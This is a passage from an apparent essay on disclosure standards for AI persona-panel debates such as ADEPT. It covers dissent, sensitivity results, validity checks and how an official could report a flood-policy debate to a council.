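| Dissent | Every persona's vote and its reasons | Whether dissenters could accept the winning option |
| Sensitivity results | A comparison of two panels that differed in two seats | Separate seat changes, other models, other orders and a baseline without personas |
| Validity checks | Examples of false or unverified claims, and a proposal for expert review | Results from expert review, human panels or planted flaws |

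ADEPT describes the debates themselves well. Anyone can look up who voted for what, and the public code may fill several of the gaps, including the speaking order. An outsider could probably rebuild both debates as long as OpenAI offers the same version of o3. The paper gives much less information on whether the verdict would recur, because testing that would take more runs and variations. Zohny presents ADEPT as a proof of concept, for which one run per panel may be enough, but a hospital would need the missing results before relying on the recommendation.

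The flood official should complete every item except the results before running the first debate, then report any later changes. Zhou and colleagues set a good example in their audit. They registered their plan in advance, made five changes before screening the papers, and published the reason for each change and its likely effect. If the official drops a model halfway through, the council could use a similar note to judge whether the model was faulty or just kept choosing A.

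Disclosure has drawbacks. Long prompts are dull to read, and a company may refuse to publish a persona file that it sells. In that case, an independent reviewer could inspect the file and confirm that it doesn't prescribe the verdict, although readers would have to trust the reviewer. An official can also complete the form honestly and still run a one-sided panel, so someone has to read the answers critically.

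Most council members will read only a few lines, so the form's results should come first. In an invented example, the official could write: "B won 41 of 50 debates on model X and 17 of 50 on model Y. The consequentialist nearly always dissented. We did not compare the panel with human committees, and the homeowners had no seat on it."
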